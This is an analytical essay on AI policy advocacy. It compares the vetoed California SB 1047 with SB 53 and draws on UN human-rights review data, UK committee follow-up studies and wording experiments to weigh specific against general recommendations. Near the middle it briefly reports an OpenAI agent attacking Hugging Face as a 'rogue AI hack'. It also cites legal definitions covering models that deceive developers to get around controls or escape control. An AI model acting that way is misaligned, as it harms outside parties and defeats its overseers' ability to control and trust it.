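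A writer can sort provisions by asking whether the bill would still be worth passing without each one. If not, that provision is essential. In the vetting proposal, the start date and the two-year limit on keeping documents are tradable. The writer also has to test provisions in combination. The government could drop the inspections if developers had to publish their own figures, or drop publication if the institute kept inspecting. But if it dropped both, nobody outside the company could check anything.

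An adviser who opposes a bill can also say which changes would win their support. The legal think tank LawAI said that Congress should not pass the June draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with somewhat stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws would be "an excellent first step". An office reading that advice knows which two changes to make. A writer may prefer to give the full list of tradable provisions only to a friendly sponsor, because opponents who saw it would know which concessions to demand.

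Even with good sorting, more detail gives people more to disagree with. Suppose a proposal has seven details and a potential ally has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each, independently of the others. The chance of accepting all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. With fourteen details, it falls to 23 per cent. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real allies forgive small faults and someone who likes one strict rule will probably like the next.

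The June draft ran to 269 pages and also dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft would also have overridden many state laws, which would have drawn opposition even in a one-page bill, so its detail can't fully explain the opposition.

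The detail helped the sponsors fix the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they cut the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and limited the override of state laws to three specific functions. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the draft, then backed the July bill. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan credited the group's feedback with making the bill stronger. Other supporters still wanted changes. One asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to another statement on Capitol Releases.

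By November the bill no longer overrode stronger state laws at all. Obernolte, a longtime advocate of overriding state AI laws, is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues don't say why he isn't a sponsor. If dropping the override is the reason, the revision met one of the September letter's essentials but lost the bill's leading Republican.

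## How a vetoed bill became a law in California

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the California law that supplied the 10^26 compute threshold in earlier examples, was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Between the two decisions, a group of academics gave Newsom a report that set out principles and took no position on any bill. The wording of the three texts only partly supports the idea that a specific proposal failed and general advice succeeded.

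### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.

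The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it internally, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them.

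The vetoed bill would have required developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026 and to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the compute thresholds.

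The attorney general could have sued for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

SB 1047 was specific about systems, actors and measures, but its central duty, to take "reasonable care", was looser. A court would have had to decide what that meant, partly by comparing a developer's protocol with those of its rivals.

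### Why the governor refused

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. Newsom feared that covering only the largest and most expensive ones would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for basic functions. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory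 analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

But Newsom supported much of the bill's aim. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable "severe consequences." In his veto message, he explained his objections to SB 1047 but did not offer wording he would sign.

Newsom had given a blunter reason earlier that month, telling a technology conference that the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap.

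### The expert report

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three academics to help California develop "an effective approach" to generative AI, including guardrails against material risks. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June.

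Its eight principles are mostly general, such as balancing benefits against material risks and drawing on a broad range of evidence. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify." It reasoned that companies know most about their own models, so the state should have them disclose what they know and let outsiders check it.

On some subjects the group went further and chose between mechanisms. It favoured compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It wanted the definition of a reportable incident to start narrow, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and to widen as officials learned more. It advised against using training compute as the only threshold and called outside risk assessment "essential". It wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models.

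But the group set no deadlines or penalties and didn't choose the agency that would receive the reports. Some commenters on the draft asked for precise definitions of terms such as "incident", or for implementation details instead of broad guidance. The group recorded these requests and left most of the choices open. Among other changes in the final version, it criticized compute-only thresholds more strongly, wrote more about whistleblowers who are not employees, and added new evidence of risk. Since March, for example, Anthropic had released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

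Some officials would find such a report more useful than a bill because it let them agree on what to find out before agreeing on any prohibitions.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold. A frontier developer that also exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

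Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then. The state doesn't set the danger level, so companies can lawfully choose different ones. If a company changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

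Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in that report. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house, normally every three months. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

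The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than SB 1047's highest penalties. But a company can be fined merely for failing to publish its framework, whereas SB 1047's percentage penalties required harm or an imminent threat. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has to report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

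### Provisions compared

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California report (June 2025) | SB 53 (law, 2025) | Change from bill to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow a protocol; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Make safety practices public | Publish and follow the company's own framework | Kept, without the ban on release |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours; covers events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users; narrow at first | 15 days or 24 hours; mostly covers actual harm; the public can report too | Weakened; public reports added |
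| Whistleblower protection | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Consider protecting warnings about lawful dangers; cover for contractors left open | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Weakened |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Outside assessment is essential; no schedule | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Dropped |
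| Liability | Damages, and penalties tied to training cost | Not among the eight principles | Penalties of up to $1 million | Weakened |
| Shutdown ability | Required before training | Not among the eight principles | None | Dropped |
| Reports on in-house use | Assess the risk before use; no regular summaries | Policy should account for in-house use | Regular confidential summaries to the state | Added |

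Late changes to the bill reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Assessments of in-house models, which companies would have had to publish, became confidential summaries. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

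San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticised the exclusion of thousands of junior staff, freelancers and outside partners. The word "illusion" is a little strong, because SB 53 preserves an older labour law under which other employees can report violations. An ordinary engineer who learns that a company has ignored its own framework therefore has some protection. The engineer has less protection if the danger is serious but breaks no law, a gap that Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out.

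### Did the advice succeed where the bill failed?

The Secure AI Project, one of three groups that sponsored SB 53, and its allies wrote in a letter that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53" (quoted in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). They matched four parts of the bill to passages in the report. But they wanted the governor who had commissioned the report to sign the bill, so they had good reason to stress the connection.

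The timing partly supports them. The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. The final report came out next, and Assembly amendments then added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. SB 53's opening findings also repeat several of the report's sentences almost word for word. The report's sixth principle names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but the matching sentence in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations. Legislators drew on the report's authority without adopting its whole programme, though Bommasani and colleagues had presented the principles as a package.

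General advice can't fully explain why SB 53 became law, because SB 53 is itself a specific proposal. It specifies the systems, actors and measures about as closely as SB 1047 did, and it includes deadlines and sums of money that the report never suggested. Legislators passed both bills. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047. The difference was that the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53.

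Another reading is that the vetoed bill supplied the text and the report made it acceptable. Much of the drafting does come from SB 1047. Both bills define artificial intelligence in the same words, require an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns and get monthly updates, and include a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The academics wrote their report because of the veto, so without SB 1047 there might have been no report. They cited the bill as an attempt to make safety practices more transparent.

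This reading is also weak in one respect, because leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as SB 53's findings acknowledge, and Wiener could have taken the bill's central duty from that practice. The report also can't have made the bill acceptable by answering Newsom's main objection, because SB 53 still selects models by size and ignores how people use them. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, raised a similar objection to Newsom's 2024 one in a letter about an earlier version of SB 53, asking for thresholds based on capability, deployment and use. Newsom signed the bill anyway.

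In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator thezvi had doubted that Newsom really found the first bill too narrow, and thought lobbying and political calculation more likely explained the veto. The later signature fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because Newsom could consistently think size is a poor basis for strict safety standards but an acceptable one for a disclosure requirement.

The clearest difference between the two bills is how much they required. SB 53 had no audit or shutdown requirements, no damages and no ban on dangerous releases. Anthropic, which had been cautious about SB 1047, supported SB 53. Because SB 53 required less but was about as detailed, this case gives little reason to think that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for being specific.

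We can't tell from one case how much the report mattered, because other things also changed that year, including the growing evidence of risk and the concessions made to industry. Newsom might have signed a bill as mild as SB 53 in 2024 without any report, or vetoed SB 1047 again in 2025 even with it. Outsiders also have to guess at his motives. Communicators can more safely conclude that the text of a vetoed bill is worth keeping, because Wiener had definitions and procedures ready when the report gave the governor a reason to look at the subject again.

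### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first public test was the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, which the company disclosed in July. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

That result is unsurprising given the definition. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The case for a report would have been stronger under SB 1047, which counted models acting on their own and serious failures of control. Even then, OpenAI could have argued that an attack on one start-up did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties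 or $500 million in damage. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

The expert advice may have contributed to the gap, because it favoured starting with a narrow definition. But Bommasani and colleagues also suggested letting agencies widen the definition later, which SB 53 didn't do. Its yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not of incidents.

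In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). SB 53 leaves other state laws in force, so Bonta could sue even though the hack was not a reportable incident.

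Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so it is hard to judge how well the reporting system works. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of them by January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

### Copies elsewhere

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, credits the California law with inspiring both. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so he is partly assessing his own work. The influence probably ran both ways, since the 2025 report noted that New York and Illinois were already considering bills on published safety protocols and yearly outside audits.

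The copying is easier to see in Congress. The FRONTIER Act's July text states the duty to write, follow and publish a framework in the same nine words, in the same order, as SB 53. Wiener had recommended SB 53 as a national standard in February, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The federal bill also requires the independent audits that California dropped.

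California lawmakers have returned to that subject. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, December 2026) reports on a proposal to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. This would go further than the yearly audit in the bill Newsom vetoed.

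## What officials do with specific and general recommendations

California's two bills are a single case, but there is much more evidence from outside AI. Since 2008, governments have sent each other tens of thousands of recommendations through a United Nations human rights review, and researchers in Britain have tracked what ministers did with recommendations from parliamentary committees. In both settings, officials agreed more readily to modest requests than to demanding ones. In the UN review, governments accepted specific requests less often than general ones, though partly because the specific ones tended to be more demanding.

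### The UN's human rights review

In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states examine each other's human rights records about every four and a half years. The government under review receives recommendations from the others and either accepts each one or "notes" it, which usually means rejecting it.

Governments made almost 80,000 recommendations in the first 33 sessions, according to *Framing the Picture* by Edward McMahon, a political scientist at the University of Vermont. McMahon worked with UPR Info, a Geneva non-profit that keeps a database of the recommendations, to sort them by their main verb on a five-point scale. The table gives McMahon's figures for how common each category is. The last two columns come from UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014), which checked what governments had done roughly two and a half years after their first review.

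| Category | Example | Share of all recommendations | Fully carried out by mid-term | At least some action by mid-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seek help or share information | Seek assistance from other countries | Under 1% | 33% | 53% |
| 2. Continue | Keep up the fight against torture | 16% | 30% | 64% |
| 3. Consider | Consider alternatives to detaining migrants | 8% | 26% | 47% |
| 4. General action | Take further steps on access to education | 39% | 16% | 52% |
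| 5. Specific action | Commute all death sentences to prison terms | 36% | 13% | 35% |

The verb is a rough guide to how specific a recommendation is. "Strengthen" is a general verb, but a government could follow it with a budget and a date. Such cases matter less in a collection this large. An outside check found that the coding was more than 90 per cent consistent over the life of the review.

Governments accepted 88 per cent of the recommendations in categories 1, 2 and 4, but only 55 per cent of those in categories 3 and 5. McMahon doesn't give a separate rate for specific recommendations. The 55 per cent figure also includes requests to "consider" something, which commit a government to very little and may have pulled the figure up or down.

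The other figures put the acceptance rate for specific recommendations between 45 and 67 per cent. Out of every 100 recommendations, 36 were specific and 8 asked a government to consider something, and governments accepted about 24 of these 44. If they refused all 8 "consider" requests, they accepted about 24 of the 36 specific ones, or 67 per cent. If they accepted all 8, they accepted about 16 of the specific ones, or 45 per cent. The acceptance rate for general action was at least 83 per cent, even if governments accepted every recommendation in categories 1 and 2. So the rate for general recommendations was at least 15 percentage points higher than for specific ones, however governments treated the "consider" requests.

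Requests to "consider" an action did surprisingly badly. McMahon (2012), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, had already found that governments accepted them less often in the first round of reviews, from 2008 to 2012. UPR Info's explanation is that governments choose this verb to soften a recommendation on a controversial subject that the other side doesn't support. A government that objects to the subject may refuse even to think about it. For AI, this suggests that a minister who opposes licensing on principle won't necessarily accept a request to "consider licensing".

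Some recommendations are easy to accept because they require nothing new. When Oman came up for review in 2011, Syria and Egypt recommended that it "Maintain its positive approach" (Beckstrand 2015, *Recommendations, Rhetoric, and Reporting*). Such recommendations raise the acceptance rate for soft wording, but a reformer learns little from them. An AI company would presumably accept a recommendation to continue its work on safety just as readily.

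### What had happened by mid-term

UPR Info asked governments, civil society groups, national human rights institutions and UN agencies what had happened to 20,452 first-round recommendations to 165 countries. It received comments on 11,527 of them. Governments had fully carried out 18 per cent of these and partly carried out another 30 per cent. They had taken some action on 52 per cent of the general recommendations but only 35 per cent of the specific ones.

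UPR Info gives two figures for the share of general recommendations that governments partially implemented: 34 per cent in its text and 36 per cent in its chart. The chart is almost certainly right, because adding its figure to the 16 per cent that were fully implemented gives the 52 per cent total that UPR Info reports, and the chart's four outcomes add up to 100 per cent.

The uneven mix of respondents is a more serious problem. Civil society groups sent more than 800 submissions, while only 30 governments had written mid-term reports. Governments tend to list everything they have done, and campaigners tend to stress what is missing. All four types of respondent commented on Kenya, but only civil society groups commented on the United States. Nobody commented on 44 per cent of the recommendations, sometimes because nobody knew what the government had done. If vague recommendations were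 harder to comment on, the ones left in the sample may be clearer than average.

The comparison also can't show that a recommendation caused the action. In May 2011 Slovenia recommended that Sierra Leone act against the exploitation of children, starting by ratifying two named treaties on child labour. Sierra Leone ratified both the following month. UPR Info counts this as a success, but a government that ratifies two treaties within weeks had probably started work on them earlier. Slovenia's recommendation may have sped up the ratifications, or Slovenia may have asked for something Sierra Leone was already about to do.

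Despite its own results, UPR Info advises governments to make specific, measurable and time-bound recommendations because they leave the least room for token action. A government can hold one workshop on access to education and report that it has taken "further steps", but it can't easily claim to have commuted all death sentences while prisoners remain on death row. McMahon also prefers specific recommendations, other things being equal, though he grants that the subject or the country may sometimes call for softer wording. Governments haven't taken this advice, and the mix of specific and general recommendations hardly changed over the life of the review.

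### Accepting is not the same as doing

Governments in the UN review were much more likely to act on recommendations they had accepted. By mid-term, they had acted on 55 per cent of these and 19 per cent of those they had only noted. The rate was highest, at 66 per cent, for promises they had volunteered.

These figures suggest that specific recommendations fall behind at the point of acceptance. Suppose the chance of action depended only on whether a government had accepted the recommendation, and not on its wording. Using the ranges above, general recommendations would then lead to action between 49 and 55 per cent of the time, and specific ones between 35 and 43 per cent. The observed rates, 52 and 35 per cent, fall within these ranges.

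Lower acceptance could therefore explain anywhere from about a third of the 17-point gap to all of it. If it explains nearly all of the gap, governments that had accepted a specific recommendation acted on it about as often as on a general one. The calculation is rough because it combines acceptance rates from 33 sessions with action rates from the first round. But it gives communicators some reason to try to win agreement to a specific request instead of making the request vaguer from the start.

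Governments sometimes accept or act on recommendations they first refused. In February 2009 Canada declined a recommendation to reconsider its position on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, because of concerns about the declaration's wording. It endorsed the declaration in November 2010. China, also reviewed in February 2009, refused recommendations to reduce the number of crimes punishable by death, then cut the number from 68 to 55 in 2011. Denmark refused 51 recommendations at its 2011 review and accepted 20 of them three years later. Similarly, much of the text of California's vetoed SB 1047 returned in SB 53.

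An official can also accept a recommendation and then do something else. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of British MPs that examines government spending, gets unusually good responses, with departments formally accepting nearly 90 per cent of its recommendations. In *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?*, Elston and Zhang followed all 524 actions the government had accepted from the committee's work in 2010–12. By November 2020, departments had reported 93.7 per cent of them as implemented.

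However, the departments themselves judged whether they had carried out the recommendations. In 2011 the committee asked the Department of Health to clarify its rules on personal budgets for social care and to develop a complaints process. The department accepted the recommendation, changed its timetable three times, and then declared the action complete without introducing the new appeal system it had promised. It offered only to do further work on appeals by April 2020.

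In another case, the committee asked for the information the government used to judge local plans for managing flood risk. The environment department promised to complete an evaluation in about three years. It then closed the action early without completing the evaluation and pointed to material already public.

The flood request was a fairly straightforward call for disclosure, yet the department still overstated its compliance. Because the request was clear, Elston and Zhang could see the shortfall. If the committee had asked for "greater openness about flood risk", the same public material might have passed as a full answer, and it would have been hard to object.

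The same risk applies to AI. A minister could accept the vetting proposal, ask developers to describe their existing checks, and report the recommendation as implemented. The proposal would make that much harder by requiring the AI Security Institute to inspect the records of 100 users and publish the results. Elston and Zhang suggest further safeguards, including precise completion dates, limits on revising deadlines, and explicit rules on when a department may call an action complete. They also want departments to state which parts of a recommendation they have dropped.

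### Committees that ask for less

House of Commons select committees are groups of MPs who examine a department or subject and publish reports, to which the government normally replies. *Selective Influence* (Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, 2011) studied what became of recommendations these committees made between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40 per cent of them, less than half the rate for the Public Accounts Committee.

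Many of the recommendations were hard to follow up. Russell and Benton left out 12 per cent of the potential recommendations because they couldn't tell what the committee wanted. They judged only 37 per cent of the rest to be easy to measure, so a researcher could readily check the outcome of about a third of the original set. Committees have clerks, specialist advisers and the power to call witnesses, so a small campaign group shouldn't assume that its own requests are any clearer.

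About a third of the select committees' calls for larger policy change succeeded, which isn't far below the general acceptance rate of 40 per cent. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a recommendation can succeed without being formally accepted, or be accepted and then fail. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that only small requests are worth making.

*A critical analysis of post-legislative scrutiny in the UK Parliament* (Caygill, 2019) examined committees in both Houses that review how existing laws are working. Caygill found a strong relationship between the strength of a recommendation and whether the government accepted it. From this he argues that committees write weaker recommendations to get more of them accepted.

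If Caygill is right, a committee's acceptance rate is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose a committee thinks a law on data centres needs new inspection powers. The minister might refuse a request for those powers but agree to keep the need for inspections under review. Making the weaker request would raise the committee's acceptance rate without changing anything at a data centre. A communicator who reports to funders on how many requests officials have accepted has the same incentive to make weaker requests.

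Caygill measured how strong the recommendations were, not how specific. The finding therefore supports the view that officials resist demanding requests, but it provides little evidence about the effect of precise wording.

How well departments follow through also depends on the type of work. In the Public Accounts Committee's record, departments were fastest and most thorough with changes to their own management, guidance to other bodies, and control of agencies. They were slower to disclose information or change how they managed contractors. Research and data projects came last, partly because they take a long time. Departments also tended to report such projects as finished before the results were known. An official who accepts a recommendation to "study the risks of AI agents" may therefore report success long before the study has any findings.

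### Separating wording from demand

McMahon describes the UN categories as generally reflecting increasing levels of effort, including political and financial resources. The scale therefore combines two qualities distinguished earlier, how precisely a recommendation states the action and how much it demands. When governments refuse specific recommendations more often, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the precision or the demand put them off.

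The difference is easier to see with requests about AI:

| | Small demand | Large demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | By 1 March 2027, publish the number of frontier models that the AI Security Institute tested in 2026 | By 30 June 2027, introduce a bill requiring a licence to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| **General** | Keep the risks of frontier models under review | Bring the development of frontier AI under democratic control |

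A minister would probably accept both requests in the left-hand column and hesitate over both in the right-hand column. The UN figures tend to compare the general request on the left with the specific one on the right. A researcher would have to compare requests within the same column to isolate the effect of precise wording.

Beckstrand partly did this with a statistical analysis of the first round of reviews. Governments were more likely to reject a recommendation the more it demanded of them. Rejection was also more likely from governments with worse human rights records, and for recommendations about a specific international obligation or a political right such as a basic freedom. Governments were more willing to accept recommendations on women's and children's rights. But Beckstrand built on UPR Info's coding, so his measure of demand may well also reflect precision.

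Subject matter could also explain part of the gap in action. By mid-term, governments had failed to act on 77 per cent of recommendations about the death penalty and 90 per cent of those about freedom of movement, but had acted on 78 per cent of those about HIV and AIDS. A call to abolish the death penalty is specific by nature, and governments that use it have strong reasons to refuse. If such subjects attract more specific recommendations, governments will act on specific recommendations less often even if the wording has no effect.

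The mix of countries could also help explain why specific recommendations were acted on less often than general ones, by 17 points overall. Western states made specific recommendations more often than African and Asian states did, and a government may respond differently to the same request depending on whether it comes from a regional ally or a former colonial power. The rate of action also differed by region, from 33 per cent in Asia to 63 per cent in Eastern Europe. An adviser who attributes the whole gap to the choice of verb would be overlooking these differences.

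These influences mostly make specific wording look worse than it is, but some make it look better. People who expect a refusal often soften a request before they send it, as Caygill suspects committees do, so some of the least welcome ideas end up in general wording and lower its success rate. Specific wording may also be more common when a request is close to success anyway, as perhaps with the two treaties in Sierra Leone. Specific wording could therefore reduce success by more than 17 points, though a smaller reduction is more likely because specific requests also tend to demand more.

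General recommendations are also easier to score as implemented. UPR Info points out that people can interpret even a minimal step as partial or full implementation of a general recommendation. The 52 per cent therefore includes some actions that would not have counted as implementing a specific request on the same subject. To separate all these effects, a researcher would have to randomly assign officials different wordings of the same request.

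### When is a specific request worth the lower odds?

A communicator has to choose a wording even without such a study. One way to think about the choice is to multiply the chance that officials act by the benefit if they do. A specific request is the better bet if

p_s × B_s > p_g × B_g

where p is the chance of action, B is the benefit when officials act, and the letters s and g stand for specific and general. With the UN rates, p_s is 0.35 and p_g is 0.52. Dividing one by the other gives 0.52 ÷ 0.35 = 1.49. The action that follows a specific request must therefore achieve about one and a half times as much, on average, as the action that follows a general one.

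Suppose a campaigner asks a minister for "better checks on who can use AI models with relaxed safeguards". The minister would either do nothing or write to developers, four of which would then start checking their users' identities. The detailed vetting duty would be the better request if acting on it led at least six developers to start these checks. A legal duty on every developer of a covered model could well have that effect, but a request that specified the exact wording of the minister's letter probably wouldn't.

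The answer depends on what counts as action. If only full implementation counts, the rates are 16 per cent for general recommendations and 13 per cent for specific ones, and the break-even falls to 1.23. If each partial implementation counts as half a success, the rates are 34 and 24 per cent, and the break-even is about 1.4.

The break-even also depends on how much of the gap comes from the wording. If half of the 17 points were due to heavier demands and harder subjects, a specific version of the same request would lead to action 43.5 per cent of the time, and the break-even would be 1.2. It would also fall if some of the actions were existing work under a new label, and this happened more often with general recommendations. If that were true of a third of the actions credited to general recommendations and a tenth of those credited to specific ones, the rates of real action would be about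 35 and 32 per cent, and specific requests would need to achieve only 1.1 times as much. Both adjustments are guesses, but they show that 1.5 is probably too high.

The calculation leaves out the harm a refusal can do. A group that sends an office repeated unacceptable demands may find it harder to get a meeting. It also leaves out the chance to make a smaller request after a refusal. If the minister rejects the vetting duty, the campaigner can still ask for the letter to developers, whereas someone who starts with the general request and gets a warm reply may have no obvious next step. The UN rates also come from governments answering other governments about human rights. A legislator's office that has asked for bill text is presumably much more likely to accept a specific proposal than these rates suggest, and an office that has never dealt with AI may be less likely to.

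### The missing record for AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparable record for AI, although the material to compile one exists. Two American collections of recommendations would be good places to start.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Unlike most advisers, it supplied draft legal text for many of its recommendations. Congress later put some of the commission's ideas into its annual defence acts. This makes the commission a popular example of the value of being specific, but its successes alone can't show whether the draft text helped. Finding out would require comparing the adoption rates of its recommendations with and without draft text.

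Even a full comparison would need careful interpretation, because the commission may have drafted text mainly for ideas that congressional staff already liked and that would have done better anyway. National security proposals can also be added to a yearly defence bill, an option most AI safety proposals lack.

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received more than 10,000 comments and published the plan in July. A researcher could match the comments to the plan, but this would make general comments look more successful than they were, because almost any plan would satisfy a request to "promote innovation". A request for a particular testing programme at a particular agency could easily fail to match. Where hundreds of people asked for the same thing, nobody could tell whose comment had influenced the plan or whether officials had already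 intended to do it.

Including a recommendation in the plan is also closer to accepting it than to implementing it. The agency still has to find the money and staff, and it may later report the recommendation as complete after only modest progress, as British departments did. The researcher would need to check again after a year or two to see what the agency had done.

A useful first study could be small, with 200 recommendations drawn at random from the comments. Two people who don't know which recommendations succeeded could independently score each one for precision and for how much it would require the government to do. Others could then search earlier bills and orders to find recommendations already under way, and check what the responsible agency had done about each one by a fixed date. If half were specific and half general, a gap as large as the UN's 17 points would probably show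 up, but a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

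## Experiments on wording and on informing policymakers

Psychologists and medical researchers have tested the effect of specific wording by randomly giving people different versions of the same advice. The students, doctors and patients in these experiments mostly responded better to the specific version. Trials with legislators and mayors have tested other things, such as whether officials act on research and whether a story attracts more attention than expert facts.

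### Students and a tetanus injection

Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, gave students messages about tetanus that varied in how frightening they were and in whether they included a specific plan for getting vaccinated or only a general recommendation. Students who read the more frightening messages had more favorable attitudes toward vaccination and stronger intentions to get it, but the level of fear did not affect how many got vaccinated. Students given a specific plan got vaccinated significantly more often, though the plan worked only if the message had also caused some alarm.

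The best-known version of this story comes from Malcolm Gladwell's book *The Tipping Point*. In the retelling by Anecdote's *Tetanus icky not so sticky*, a podcast for business storytellers, 3 per cent of students got the injection after reading a booklet about tetanus. The rate rose to 28 per cent when the booklet also included the injection times and a campus map with the health centre circled. The retelling describes two successive experiments, but Leventhal and colleagues describe one study that varied both features, so the figures are best treated as approximate. Even on these figures, 72 per cent of the students who had the map did not get the injection.

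Both booklets recommended the same free injection, so the map made the next step easier to take without making the request more demanding. A campaigner can do something similar for a legislator's aide by supplying the bill number, the deadline for amendments and the name of the person drafting the text. These details don't make the proposed policy more precise, so the experiment is better evidence about how to word a request than about how detailed a law should be.

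It also doesn't show that fear is useless. In pooled results from many experiments with more than 27,000 participants in total, frightening messages had a modest positive effect on both attitudes and behaviour.

### Doctors and clinical guidelines

Medical guidelines are closer to policy recommendations, because experts write them for professionals who decide what to do. In a trial that Shekelle and colleagues published in 2000, doctors received either a specific or a vague guideline on low back pain. They then read descriptions of patients and decided whether to order electrodiagnostic tests, which check how well nerves and muscles work. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, doctors with the specific guideline ordered significantly more tests for patients who needed them and significantly fewer for those who did not.

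Specific wording therefore made these doctors more accurate, rather than simply making them order more tests. Vague wording about AI could also cause both kinds of error. An official who has to impose "appropriate checks" might burden harmless models and overlook dangerous ones. But the patients in the trial were hypothetical, and doctors faced no cost or complaint for ordering unnecessary tests.

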